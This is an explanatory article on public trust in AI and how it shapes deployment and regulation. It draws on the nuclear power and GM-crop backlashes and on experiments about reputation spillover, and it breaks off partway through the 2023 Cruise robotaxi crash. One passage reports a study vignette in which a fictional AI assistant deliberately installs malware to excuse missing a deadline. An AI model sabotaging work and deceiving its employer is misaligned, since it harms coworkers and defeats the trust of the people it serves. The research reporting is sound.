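# Public trust in AI and its effect on deployment and regulation

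## What trust, reputation and political feasibility mean here

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is ordinary people's willingness to rely on AI systems, the companies that build them and the officials who supervise them, without being able to check any of them. It may affect deployment, because people decide whether to use AI products and towns decide whether to allow data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems and use a great deal of electricity. It may also affect the control of AI, meaning enforceable limits that governments set on building or using it.

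Data centres and AI regulation had both become election issues in the United States by late 2026. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures at the November midterms, according to Pandey (2026) in the Axios article *AI's four colliding crises*, and the Democrats were preparing a large batch of AI bills for the Congress they had just won. Opinion elsewhere is often more favourable. In a Gallup poll of 37 countries, good feelings about AI outweighed bad ones in 34, and Americans were the most worried, according to Cave in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*.

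People mean different things when they say they distrust AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) mentions opposition to data centres, students who boo any reference to AI at graduation ceremonies and the argument over AI at work, and adds that laws and policies define "artificial intelligence" in very different ways. Someone who tells a pollster "I don't trust AI" may have any of these in mind, so the terms need careful definition.

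### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on an AI system, a company or a regulator that one cannot check oneself. A patient who takes the dose a chatbot suggests without asking a pharmacist trusts the chatbot. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. The chatbot is trustworthy about doses if it reliably gets them right, even if every patient distrusts it.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that people endlessly discuss trust in public but seldom connect it to trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These figures don't show which doctors or journalists deserve trust, and people misplace both trust and mistrust. Professionals handed billions to the fraudster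 Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their children to measles. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust because anyone who lacks it has to hide that.

A general attitude is also a poor guide to a particular decision. A customer may think little of bank managers in general but have good reason to trust her own. O'Neill (2011), in *Perverting Trust*, therefore argued that people place trust well only by judging others in specific matters. In a public talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said, "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge."

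On this view, a fall in trust in AI is not bad in itself. If a chatbot invents legal cases, the lawyers who stop relying on it have become better judges of it, and a publicity campaign that persuaded them to rely on it again would leave them worse off.

### Using AI without trusting it

A person may also trust or distrust a system's answers, the company that sells it, or the regulator that is supposed to oversee the company, and these attitudes may differ. In a US Census Bureau survey of June 2025, 35% of respondents reported that their household had used AI to look for information, but only 14% of people trusted that information, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). In a 2026 YouGov poll, 48% of American adults named lack of trust in AI companies as a concern, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*. Navigator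 Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

A person can hold all three kinds of distrust and still use AI every day. An office worker might have a chatbot draft her emails but read every draft because she expects mistakes. She might also assume that the company will misuse her data and that Congress will do what lobbyists ask. She keeps using the chatbot because she can catch its mistakes in seconds and her employer pays for it. Since she checks the work, she is not relying on it in the sense that trust requires. Users like her are probably common. In the YouGov poll, 55% of people with at least one worry about AI used it every week, compared with 61% of people with none, a small difference. Weekly users were much more positive about AI's effect on society than people who never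 use it, but YouGov could not tell whether using AI had made them more positive or whether they had been more positive to begin with.

### Acceptance and social licence

Acceptance means tolerating a technology's deployment. A pedestrian who would never ride in a driverless taxi, but does not mind them on her street, accepts them without using or trusting them. People can also use a technology without accepting it. *The PR Backlash to Big Tech's Villain Era* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun on "AI populists", who see AI as a project that billionaires are pushing onto an unwilling public. Their view hardly depends on whether they find ChatGPT useful.

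Social licence is the informal public permission that an industry needs in order to operate. A company can lose it while holding every legal permit for a data centre, for example if neighbours picket the site and campaign to unseat the officials who approved it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, traced the phrase to business circles of the mid-1990s or earlier. The head of an Australian bank said in August 1996 that the licence consisted of the trust banks had built, their reputation and whether the public thought they added value to communities. Managers at a Canadian forestry firm, who could find no definition, settled on "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

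*The Social Licence to Operate* says that the term has no generally agreed definition, but that perhaps the most common one is the ongoing acceptance of an organisation's operations by its stakeholders, especially local people and those able to disrupt the work or cut its profits. The ability to disrupt matters a lot for AI, because forty angry households next to a proposed site may have more influence than a national majority with a mild dislike of chatbots, and a national poll would not pick them up.

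### Reputation, and why it falls faster than it rises

Reputation is what people believe about a company or technology based on its record. Reputation spillover is the effect of one system's or company's failure on how people judge others, as when one firm's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and people think worse of a rival's. Trent (2026) argues in the blog post *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that this happens because most people use a mental shortcut, treating "AI" as a single category, and so attribute one product's mistakes to AI in general.

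The best-known account of how such beliefs change is *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* by the American psychologist Paul Slovic (1993). It argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which Slovic called the asymmetry principle. Accidents and lies are visible events, whereas safe operation gives people little to notice. Bad news also affects trust more than good news, people find its sources more credible, and distrust then keeps people away from experiences that might correct it. In the study behind the argument, students rated how 45 invented news items about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its management. They rated the damaging items as having far more effect than the reassuring ones. Slovic attributed the resulting conflicts to participatory democracy, made more severe by technological and social changes, rather than to public ignorance.

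Later studies found limits to the principle. In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) ran a similar test with 396 people in Britain, using genetically modified (GM) food, and again found that bad events had the larger effect. But most people in Britain already opposed GM food, and the pattern largely reflected this, because people with firm views for or against it interpreted the events to fit those views. Bad news still had more effect than good news only among the undecided. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) similarly found that people who initially distrusted the nuclear power or food industry remained less trusting than others after both good and bad news.

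If AI works the same way, a scandal will do the most damage among people who have not made up their minds. The United States has many such people, with 37% of adults telling the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they were equally concerned and excited about AI.

### Salience and political feasibility

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think of it. If a voter wants strict AI rules but chooses a candidate on taxes, AI is not a salient issue for that voter. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) sets out the standard model. Each voter has a preferred position S on every issue, each candidate has a position Q, and the voter gives each issue a weight b, with the weights adding up to 1. In the simplest version, the voter picks the candidate with the smallest total of b × |S − Q| across all issues.

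Suppose a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.05, and two candidates differ only on these issues. Candidate A matches her on prices and stands 4 points from her on AI. Candidate B matches her on AI and stands 1 point from her on prices. A's weighted distance from her is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and B's is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she votes for A, the closer candidate. If the weight on AI rises to 0.15 and the weight on prices drops to 0.4, A's distance becomes 0.6 and B's becomes 0.4, so she votes for B, although her opinion of AI has not changed.

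Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the "most important problem" facing the country. Wlezien argues that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think it is going, and also depend on everything else in the news. If more Americans name AI, it may be because they care more about it or because inflation has eased. Votes, protests and donations are better evidence, but harder to collect.

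Political feasibility is whether a measure can be adopted, enforced and kept, given voters, legislators, courts and organised interests. A county board may be able to impose a temporary ban on new data centres within weeks, whereas a national legislature would have to pass a limit on training the largest AI models, and courts would have to uphold it. *Understanding Political Feasibility*, by the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, uses the term more broadly, but three of its points apply here. Feasibility comes in degrees. It changes over time, because what an agent can do later depends on what it does now. It is also always relative to a particular agent, either an individual or a group that can decide and act together. People who merely share a dislike of AI are not an agent in this sense until a legislature, a party or a campaign acts for them.

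### Two routes from opinion to outcome

Public opinion can slow AI deployment or push it elsewhere through refusal, without any new law. People can decline to use a product, workers can resist it, residents can protest at a planning meeting, or a council can withhold a permit. Refusal works only where the people who object control something the company needs. A customer can cancel a subscription, but a job applicant has little to withhold from an employer that screens applicants with AI.

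Public opinion can also influence which rules pass, because officials anticipate how voters will reward or punish candidates. This can fail if, for example, voters don't consider the issue important, a well-funded industry outspends its critics, or a court strikes the rule down. In the United States, a federal law or order can also stop states from making or enforcing their own rules (preemption). Popularity alone is therefore weak evidence that a rule is politically feasible. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of citizens in countries with differing politics and economies, reports strong public support for regulating AI and suggests that current approaches to governing it often differ from what the public prefers.

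The routes sometimes overlap, as when voters use a ballot measure to make a rule that blocks a data centre. But a public might also keep new data centres out of its own counties without putting any limits on the AI systems that run elsewhere.

### Neutral and hostile opinion

Opinion is hostile when negative views of AI clearly outnumber positive ones and the issue is salient. A reasonable bar for "clearly" is a negative lead of ten points or more in polls by more than one organisation, since a smaller gap can come from sampling error or question wording. Opinion is neutral when neither side has such a lead, whether because the camps are of similar size or because most people have mixed feelings or none. Widespread dislike that few people act on fits neither category, but it is easy to mistake for hostility because polls measure the dislike and not whether people act on it.

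An NBC News survey of American registered voters, reported in Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet — for good reason*, found that 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. That is a wide gap, but it doesn't show how much the issue matters to voters. The ballot measures of November 2026 suggest that data centres matter to them, but a vote against a data centre may reflect concern about electricity bills rather than AI.

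### Three claims about trust and control

The most familiar claim is that AI needs public trust to spread. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that, to justify their valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic must win more users, persuade businesses and government agencies to buy, and obtain permits for data centres, all of which a distrustful public can obstruct. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling firm Morning Consult, is evidence against the claim because it reports that use is rising while trust falls. That finding is compatible with a weaker claim, that AI needs only acceptance. Refuting the weaker claim would require finding companies that deploy AI on schedule despite sustained objections from the people around them.

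Governments prefer the claim that regulation creates trust. O'Neill's auditing lecture explains how it could: a good system of accountability punishes untrustworthy conduct and gives non-experts evidence they can use. She doubted that most systems provide such evidence. She observed that trust had declined over two or three decades of growing accountability, in some cases because of real malpractice and in others because the reports and forms meant nothing to the people they were supposed to reassure. The claim would be weaker if trust failed to rise after an AI law took effect, or rose just as much in countries without one.

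It would also be weaker if trust in regulators merely followed from liking the technology. *Trust in risk regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) tested both causal directions in three sets of British data on GM food and concluded that trust in regulation was an expression of people's acceptance of the food rather than a cause of it. However, Poortinga and Pidgeon's 2004 respondents identified labelling, public consultation and company liability as important conditions for trusting the regulation of GM crops. People's statements about what would reassure them are weaker evidence than measures of what actually does, and a rule can make companies more trustworthy without anyone noticing.

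The last claim is that hostile opinion makes strict control of AI feasible. IPS Journal points to the banks, which faced demands for tighter regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. The claim fails if opinion is hostile and legislators still pass no binding limits, or if a court, a federal order or the next legislature soon removes the limits they pass. Because salience is part of the definition of hostility, such a failure can't be excused by saying that voters were preoccupied with other issues. The claim is also weakened if strict controls appear where opinion is neutral, for example because a security breach that most voters never heard of alarmed officials. It is only half right if a hostile public gets strict rules on where data centres may be built but none on what the AI inside them may do.

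## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops: two technologies that lost public support

Nuclear power lost much of its public support in the United States around 1980, and genetically modified crops lost much of theirs in the European Union in the late 1990s. In both places, governments tightened the law and the technology almost stopped expanding. These cases can help test whether hostile public opinion leads to strict regulation, provided one can separate the effects of opinion from what would have happened anyway.

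### Three Mile Island and the polls

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators cut back the emergency water, and the core overheated and partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

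National opinion moved less than one might expect after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In regular Harris polls, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after it, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls. The lead was back to 19 points by August. Opponents edged ahead twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its findings, but by January 1980 supporters led by 12 points. In another poll, 42% said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power and an equal share said it had not affected their opinion, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

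A bigger shift in opinion came before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, five months earlier, Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a reversal of previous years' results, and the accident hardly changed that figure. That margin met one of the tests of hostile opinion, a negative lead of ten points or more. Nine months after the accident, however, Americans still favoured building more plants in the country as a whole.

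Answers also depended heavily on the safety conditions in the question. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. Many people were apparently willing to accept nuclear power under a strict regulator, yet opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s even after rules became stricter. Rosa, a researcher at Washington State University who analysed 26 years of polls, linked much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that people may judge a technology by events that have little to do with its safety record.

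Among residents near the plant, approval of the government's handling of the emergency fell from 69% in April 1979 to 32% the following March, according to Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*. During that time, residents had read transcripts of the NRC's confused meetings during the crisis and two official reports that condemned the agency. On O'Neill's view of trust, part of this loss of trust was a correction, because residents now had better evidence of how the agency worked.

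When the NRC proposed to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building, residents shouted "liar" and "murderer" at its staff. Pennsylvania's governor then asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose experts included leading critics of nuclear power, for a second opinion. The group agreed that the release posed no serious radiation hazard, and the gas was released that summer without much trouble. Walker thinks the governor's actions eased people's fears. The critics were probably easier to believe because they had little reason to reassure anyone.

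### Stricter rules and no new orders

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 and blamed people more than equipment. Operators had received shallow training, and neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC had warned other plants after a similar valve failure in Ohio in 1977. The commissioners considered recommending a moratorium on construction permits, but the proposal narrowly missed a majority.

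The NRC had suspended new licences on its own initiative. Carter supported the pause but urged the agency to end it within six months. His advisers wanted nuclear energy, but they also feared that Edward Kennedy or Jerry Brown would use antinuclear feeling against him in the 1980 election. This is the second of the two routes by which opinion can affect policy, in which officials anticipate how voters will react. It led to a short pause in licensing and many new rules.

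The NRC installed direct telephone lines between its headquarters and every plant, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, and required better instruments and stricter operator training. From August 1980 it refused new operating licences to plants without a satisfactory emergency plan. Since state and local governments had to help write these plans, they gained something close to a veto. The Senate narrowly voted three times against removing it by letting the NRC write plans for states that would not cooperate.

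Plants became safer after the mid-1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns and safety system failures and lower radiation exposure for workers. The NRC describes the changes to its own methods as permanent. Congress did not pass a national ban on nuclear power, and plants already under construction continued to open.

US utilities had stopped ordering new reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the popular view that the accident ended new orders is hard to reconcile with the dates. Utilities ordered 231 reactors up to 1974 and only 15 afterwards, the last in 1977 (Delmas and Heiman, 2001, *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*). By September 1974 they had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). Koomey and Hultman (2011), in the blog post *Was the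 Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, date the last order to 1978, which is still before the accident. They add that utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973 and that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979.

Their explanation is mostly economic. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by around 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates then reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade to build. Companies had also begun construction with as little as a tenth of the design finished. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) likewise links the end of reactor orders to rising construction costs and delays by 1975.

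The economic objection seems right about orders for new reactors. It is weaker for the plants that utilities abandoned after 1979, because the new rules added to their cost, as Koomey and Hultman accept.

Public opposition was also part of the reason nuclear power was expensive. Delmas and Heiman describe how American opponents sued regulators for failing to enforce environmental law, and judges and Congress responded with more requirements. Construction took longer, so utilities paid more interest, and investors asked for a higher return because the rules might change again. Once a plant was finished, a state commission could stop the utility from charging customers for it. Louisiana's commission ruled a $1.4 billion investment in one reactor imprudent, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

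French opponents had no such opportunities. Support for nuclear power in France fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978, and a protester died at a demonstration against a reactor in 1977. But the courts gave opponents almost no access and parliament followed the government, so France kept building until reactors supplied over three quarters of its electricity. The comparison is imperfect because France also had few other sources of energy and a state-owned utility. Still, it shows that a technology can go ahead when opinion is this divided if people have no way to act on their views.

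The American halt lasted more than thirty years. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia joined the grid in 2023 and 2024 (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in the USA*). Public opinion had recovered well before most utilities showed any interest. Americans were split 49% to 49% on nuclear energy in 2019 (Gallup, 2019). In a survey by Bisconti Research (2026), which has long polled for the industry, 70% said they would accept a new small reactor next to the nuclear plant nearest to them. If public hostility had been the main obstacle, construction should have picked up as it faded.

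### Why the operators decided to police each other

Companies that already ran reactors had more to lose than those that might have ordered one. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the operators' chief executives formed a committee that soon created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. INPO sets standards for running plants, inspects them and rates them. In a 1979 speech, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, Selby, the chairman of a Michigan utility, described nuclear power as "on trial, probably for its life".

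In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees credits the industry's self-regulation with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after the accident. The title refers to the same fear, and Rees quotes INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." A utility with a perfect record could lose its reactors because of an accident at a badly run plant in another state.

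King, Lenox and Barnett named this situation the "reputation commons" in 2002. A commons is a resource that many people use and none of them owns, such as a fishery, which each fisher has an incentive to overfish. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an industry's reputation becomes a commons when outsiders cannot judge one company's conduct separately from its rivals'. A careless company then keeps all the money it saves on safety, while the whole industry shares the damage to its reputation. Regulators can also spread the harm by imposing one rule on every company, whoever was at fault. Investors seem to have expected the harm to spread in 1979, when shares in electric utilities in general fell after the accident.

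Companies that share a danger may still fail to cooperate, since each would prefer the others to pay for the improvements. The nuclear companies had unusual incentives to cooperate. Selby expected insurers to make INPO membership a condition of cover, and the companies wanted INPO to be credible so that the NRC would stay out of their management. INPO relied on peer pressure, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". After inspectors found in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, the NRC closed the plant for two years and INPO pressed the company's board into replacing its top executives.

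It is uncertain how much of the improvement in safety was due to INPO, because the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. The chemical industry gives some reason for caution about crediting self-regulation. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved in the days after each one. Accidents hurt these share prices more after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a gas leak at an Indian plant killed thousands. The effect shrank after the industry launched a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Yet earlier studies had found that the programme's members cut pollution no faster than other companies. The programme had no outside auditors, and apparently made the industry look safer without making its members any more trustworthy.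 INPO, by contrast, based its ratings on inspections of its members' plants.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Official reassurances about beef damaged the reputation of European food regulators just as GM crops arrived. British ministers had insisted for years that people could safely eat beef from herds with BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 they admitted that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in several young people. GM soya from the United States reached Europe that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. BSE has nothing to do with genetic modification, but the officials who said the soya was safe belonged to the same system that had defended the beef.

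But BSE can't be the whole explanation. The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, covered GM food in late 1996, after the British admission. Among people with a definite view, about two thirds supported it in Britain, the centre of the beef crisis, compared with only about three in ten in Austria, which had not yet found a case of BSE. British support fell below half by 1999, after two years of campaigns and press coverage. Slovic's asymmetry principle fits this sequence better than a direct effect of BSE does, since the scandal may have prepared people to believe later bad news about food.

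Shoppers could act on their opinions without any new law. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, and it was popular. In 1998 and 1999 the chains competed to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and they stopped selling the paste too. A few retailers decided for millions of customers, many of whom had no strong view.

Governments stopped approving new GM crops at about the same time. The last approval came in October 1998, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. They had enough votes to do this without legislation. Earlier approvals remained valid.

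The EU passed the rules in 2003. Companies must obtain EU-wide approval after a risk assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. They must also label food made from GM crops, including oil in which no altered DNA remains, but accidental traces of up to 0.9% need no label. Each business in the supply chain must record where GM material came from and where it went. In May 2004 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM sweetcorn for import and ended the halt, although national ministers had failed to agree on it.

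The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt in approving GM crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that bans in six EU countries were not based on adequate risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe, and the EU's labelling laws stayed in place. The national bans were hard to remove, and in 2009 EU ministers rejected the European Commission's attempt to make Austria and Hungary lift theirs.

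A 2015 EU directive allowed governments to ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, so they no longer had to claim that it was dangerous. Seventeen countries and regions of two others opted out that year. EU farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. But the EU imports large quantities of GM soya to feed its livestock. Meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no GM label, and few shoppers know that the animals ate GM feed.

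European hostility to GM crops led to both a halt on all approvals and stricter rules. The halt lasted less than six years, but GM crops have been nearly absent from European fields for more than twenty-five. The stricter rules remain, though they probably did not make food much safer, since regulators had found no harm from the crops they had already approved.

The law did not bring acceptance either. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, six years after the new system took effect, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and supporters were not a majority in any country. One reason may be that trust in regulation follows from accepting GM food rather than leading to it, as Poortinga and Pidgeon's British results suggest. Another may be that manufacturers treated the label as a warning and changed their recipes to avoid it, so shoppers rarely had the chance to buy a labelled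 product and find it unremarkable. The law did benefit people who objected to GM food by giving them a reliable way to refuse it, even if it never changed their minds.

Public attention to GM crops faded more than opposition to them. In a 2019 survey for the food safety authority, only about a quarter of respondents chose GM ingredients as a concern, fewer than chose pesticides or antibiotic residues in meat. Even so, no government had much to gain from reopening the issue.

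The EU has been more willing to loosen the rules for gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM laws applied to gene-edited crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The agreement requires labels on seed bags for these plants but not on food made from them. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules, and governments can still stop farmers from growing them.

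### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some advocates of AI safety hope for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten people into action but not catastrophic. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a forum post, advises them to decide in advance which policies they would want and to find allies who favour regulation for other reasons. It acknowledges that a single case is weak evidence. The poll figures also give advocates a reason to act quickly after an accident, because most of the damage to national support for nuclear power had faded within five months of Three Mile Island.

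AI is much harder to refuse than nuclear power or genetically modified crops. Utilities needed permits and enormous loans, and seed companies needed farmers and a handful of supermarket chains, so a few institutions could stop them on the public's behalf. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots before most governments had any law about them. Chatbot users also benefit directly, whereas herbicide-resistant soya gave European shoppers no noticeable benefit. Banning chatbots would therefore take something away from voters, which banning the soya did not. Data centres are the part of AI most like a reactor, since they have fixed sites, permits and neighbours, so local bans on them are easier to pass.

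The nuclear operators' solution would also be hard for AI companies to copy. American utilities mostly served separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers, and a regulator that could close a plant backed INPO. AI companies compete for the same users, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model without joining an institute. The EU AI Act relies on the expectation that regulation will create trust, which the GM laws of 2003 did not meet.

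AI is also harder to stop at a border than GM crops are. Customs officers can test a shipload of soya, but they can't inspect a model that someone downloads as a file or uses through a server on another continent. If the EU banned the training of large AI models, Europeans could still use models trained elsewhere, just as EU farmers feed their cattle imported GM soya that they may not legally grow.

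## How one system's failure affects trust in the others: experiments and the Cruise crash

The nuclear operators who founded INPO assumed that the public would blame all of them for one utility's accident. If people treat AI the same way, a failure at one company will lower trust in the others, however careful they are. Psychologists have tested this idea with invented stories. The driverless taxi business offers a real case. In 2023, a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's rival Waymo stayed in business.

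### A saboteur in the office

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two online experiments with 720 and 684 American adults. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Each participant read a short fictional story about an office assistant who does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Some read that the assistant was a person and others that it was an AI.

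In one version of the story, the department has an important deadline, and the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This badly disrupts the other employees' work, and many of them are scolded for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant follows the standard procedure to download specialist software, and the day passes as usual.

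Participants then rated the assistant, and the wider group it belonged to, on scales from 1 to 7. They rated how likely each was to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal after an authority figure had told it not to, and how likely each was to act well, for example by saving someone at its own risk. They also judged whether each deserved moral concern, such as respectful treatment.

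In the first experiment, the wider group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants, and the sabotage damaged the reputation of both to a similar degree. In the second, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the blame spread from one AI to all AIs, but not from one human to all humans. The average ratings of how likely each group was to act immorally were as follows.

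| Group | After the ordinary download | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Participants mostly blamed the culprit. When Ezal was an AI, the sabotage raised its rating by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general by 1.10.

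The researchers reported effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after removing what the other factors explain. By a common rule of thumb, 1% is small, 6% medium and 14% large. In the first experiment, the sabotage explained 13% of the variation in how immoral people expected the group to be, 6% for good behaviour and 2% for moral concern. In the second, the double standard was real but fairly small. The difference between AIs and humans in how far the blame spread explained 4% of the variation for immoral behaviour, 4% for good behaviour and under 1% for moral concern.

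The phrase "double standard" can also mislead, because even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). AIs' reputation fell further than humans' did, but it had started higher.

The comparison between AIs and humans is uneven too. "Humans in general" includes the participants, their families and everyone they have met, so one person's sabotage at work can't teach them much about the whole group. In the first experiment, where the human group was as narrow as the AI group, people generalised about both. The second experiment also added a name, broadened the groups and asked everyone about both groups, so it can't show which change mattered. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see humans as varied and AIs as much alike, but they did not test this.

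### When a government algorithm gets it wrong

Longoni, Cian and Kyung had already tested that explanation in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), which reports 13 preregistered studies of AI failures in government, with 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news story about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a reassessment. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person doing that job.

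People who had read about an algorithm rated Kentucky's algorithm 5.32 out of 7 on average for likelihood of error, while those who had read about a person rated Kentucky's employee 4.84. The gap is 0.36 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium. It was almost the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In the main studies it ranged from about a third to two thirds of a standard deviation.

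The explanation comes from research on outgroups, which finds that people tend to think the members of a group they don't belong to are all alike. Participants in one study rated government algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than government employees doing the same work (4.46), and this belief statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms made no difference, so even people who know how algorithms work apparently may assume that Michigan's is much like Arkansas's.

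Two kinds of information removed the effect. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common, the error participants expected from the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly higher than for a person. In the other study, the second algorithm made only a first calculation and a person made the final decision. Participants gave this arrangement 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person. The effect was stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology.

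In a smaller supplementary study, participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, and then rated another of the same kind. They expected more errors from a second algorithm (5.14) than from a second person (4.46) or a second brand (4.21). A Cruise crash may therefore do less harm to other companies if people see it as the company's failure than if they see it as a robot's.

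The failures also made people less willing to use public services. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan said they would be less likely to apply for the same benefits in their own state if it also used an algorithm. Their stated likelihood of applying was 0.55 standard deviations lower than that of parents who had read about a person's mistakes.

### What invented stories leave out

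In a vignette experiment, people learn one fact about a system and give their opinion within minutes. Neither team followed up weeks later to see whether the effect lasted. That is a serious gap, because most of the drop in national support for nuclear power after Three Mile Island had faded within five months. Real customers also have more than one fact to consider. They may have used a rival product for a year without trouble, or need a cheap ride home.

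The studies also did not measure trust itself. Manoli and colleagues asked for moral judgements of an AI that schemes to cover its laziness, but most real failures are errors, and a person can think badly of AIs and still rely on one. The Longoni studies came closer by asking whether people would apply for benefits, but people can state an intention without acting on it, so their answers are weak evidence of what someone short of money would do.

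The Longoni studies also had no group that read about no failure, so part of the gap might come from doubts people already had about algorithms. The researchers reply that such doubts should have persisted after participants read the information about contractors, and they did not. This is reasonable, but the researchers told participants outright that these algorithms would be hard to put in one group, which comes close to telling them how to answer.

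People seem to generalise from direct experience too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" study in which people worked with several algorithms on forecasting and sorting tasks. After one performed badly, they were less willing to use unrelated ones. Together, the experiments make it likely that one AI system's failure affects how people see others, at least briefly and when they know little else about them.

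### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, which was about 80% owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis, or robotaxis. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She suffered serious injuries.

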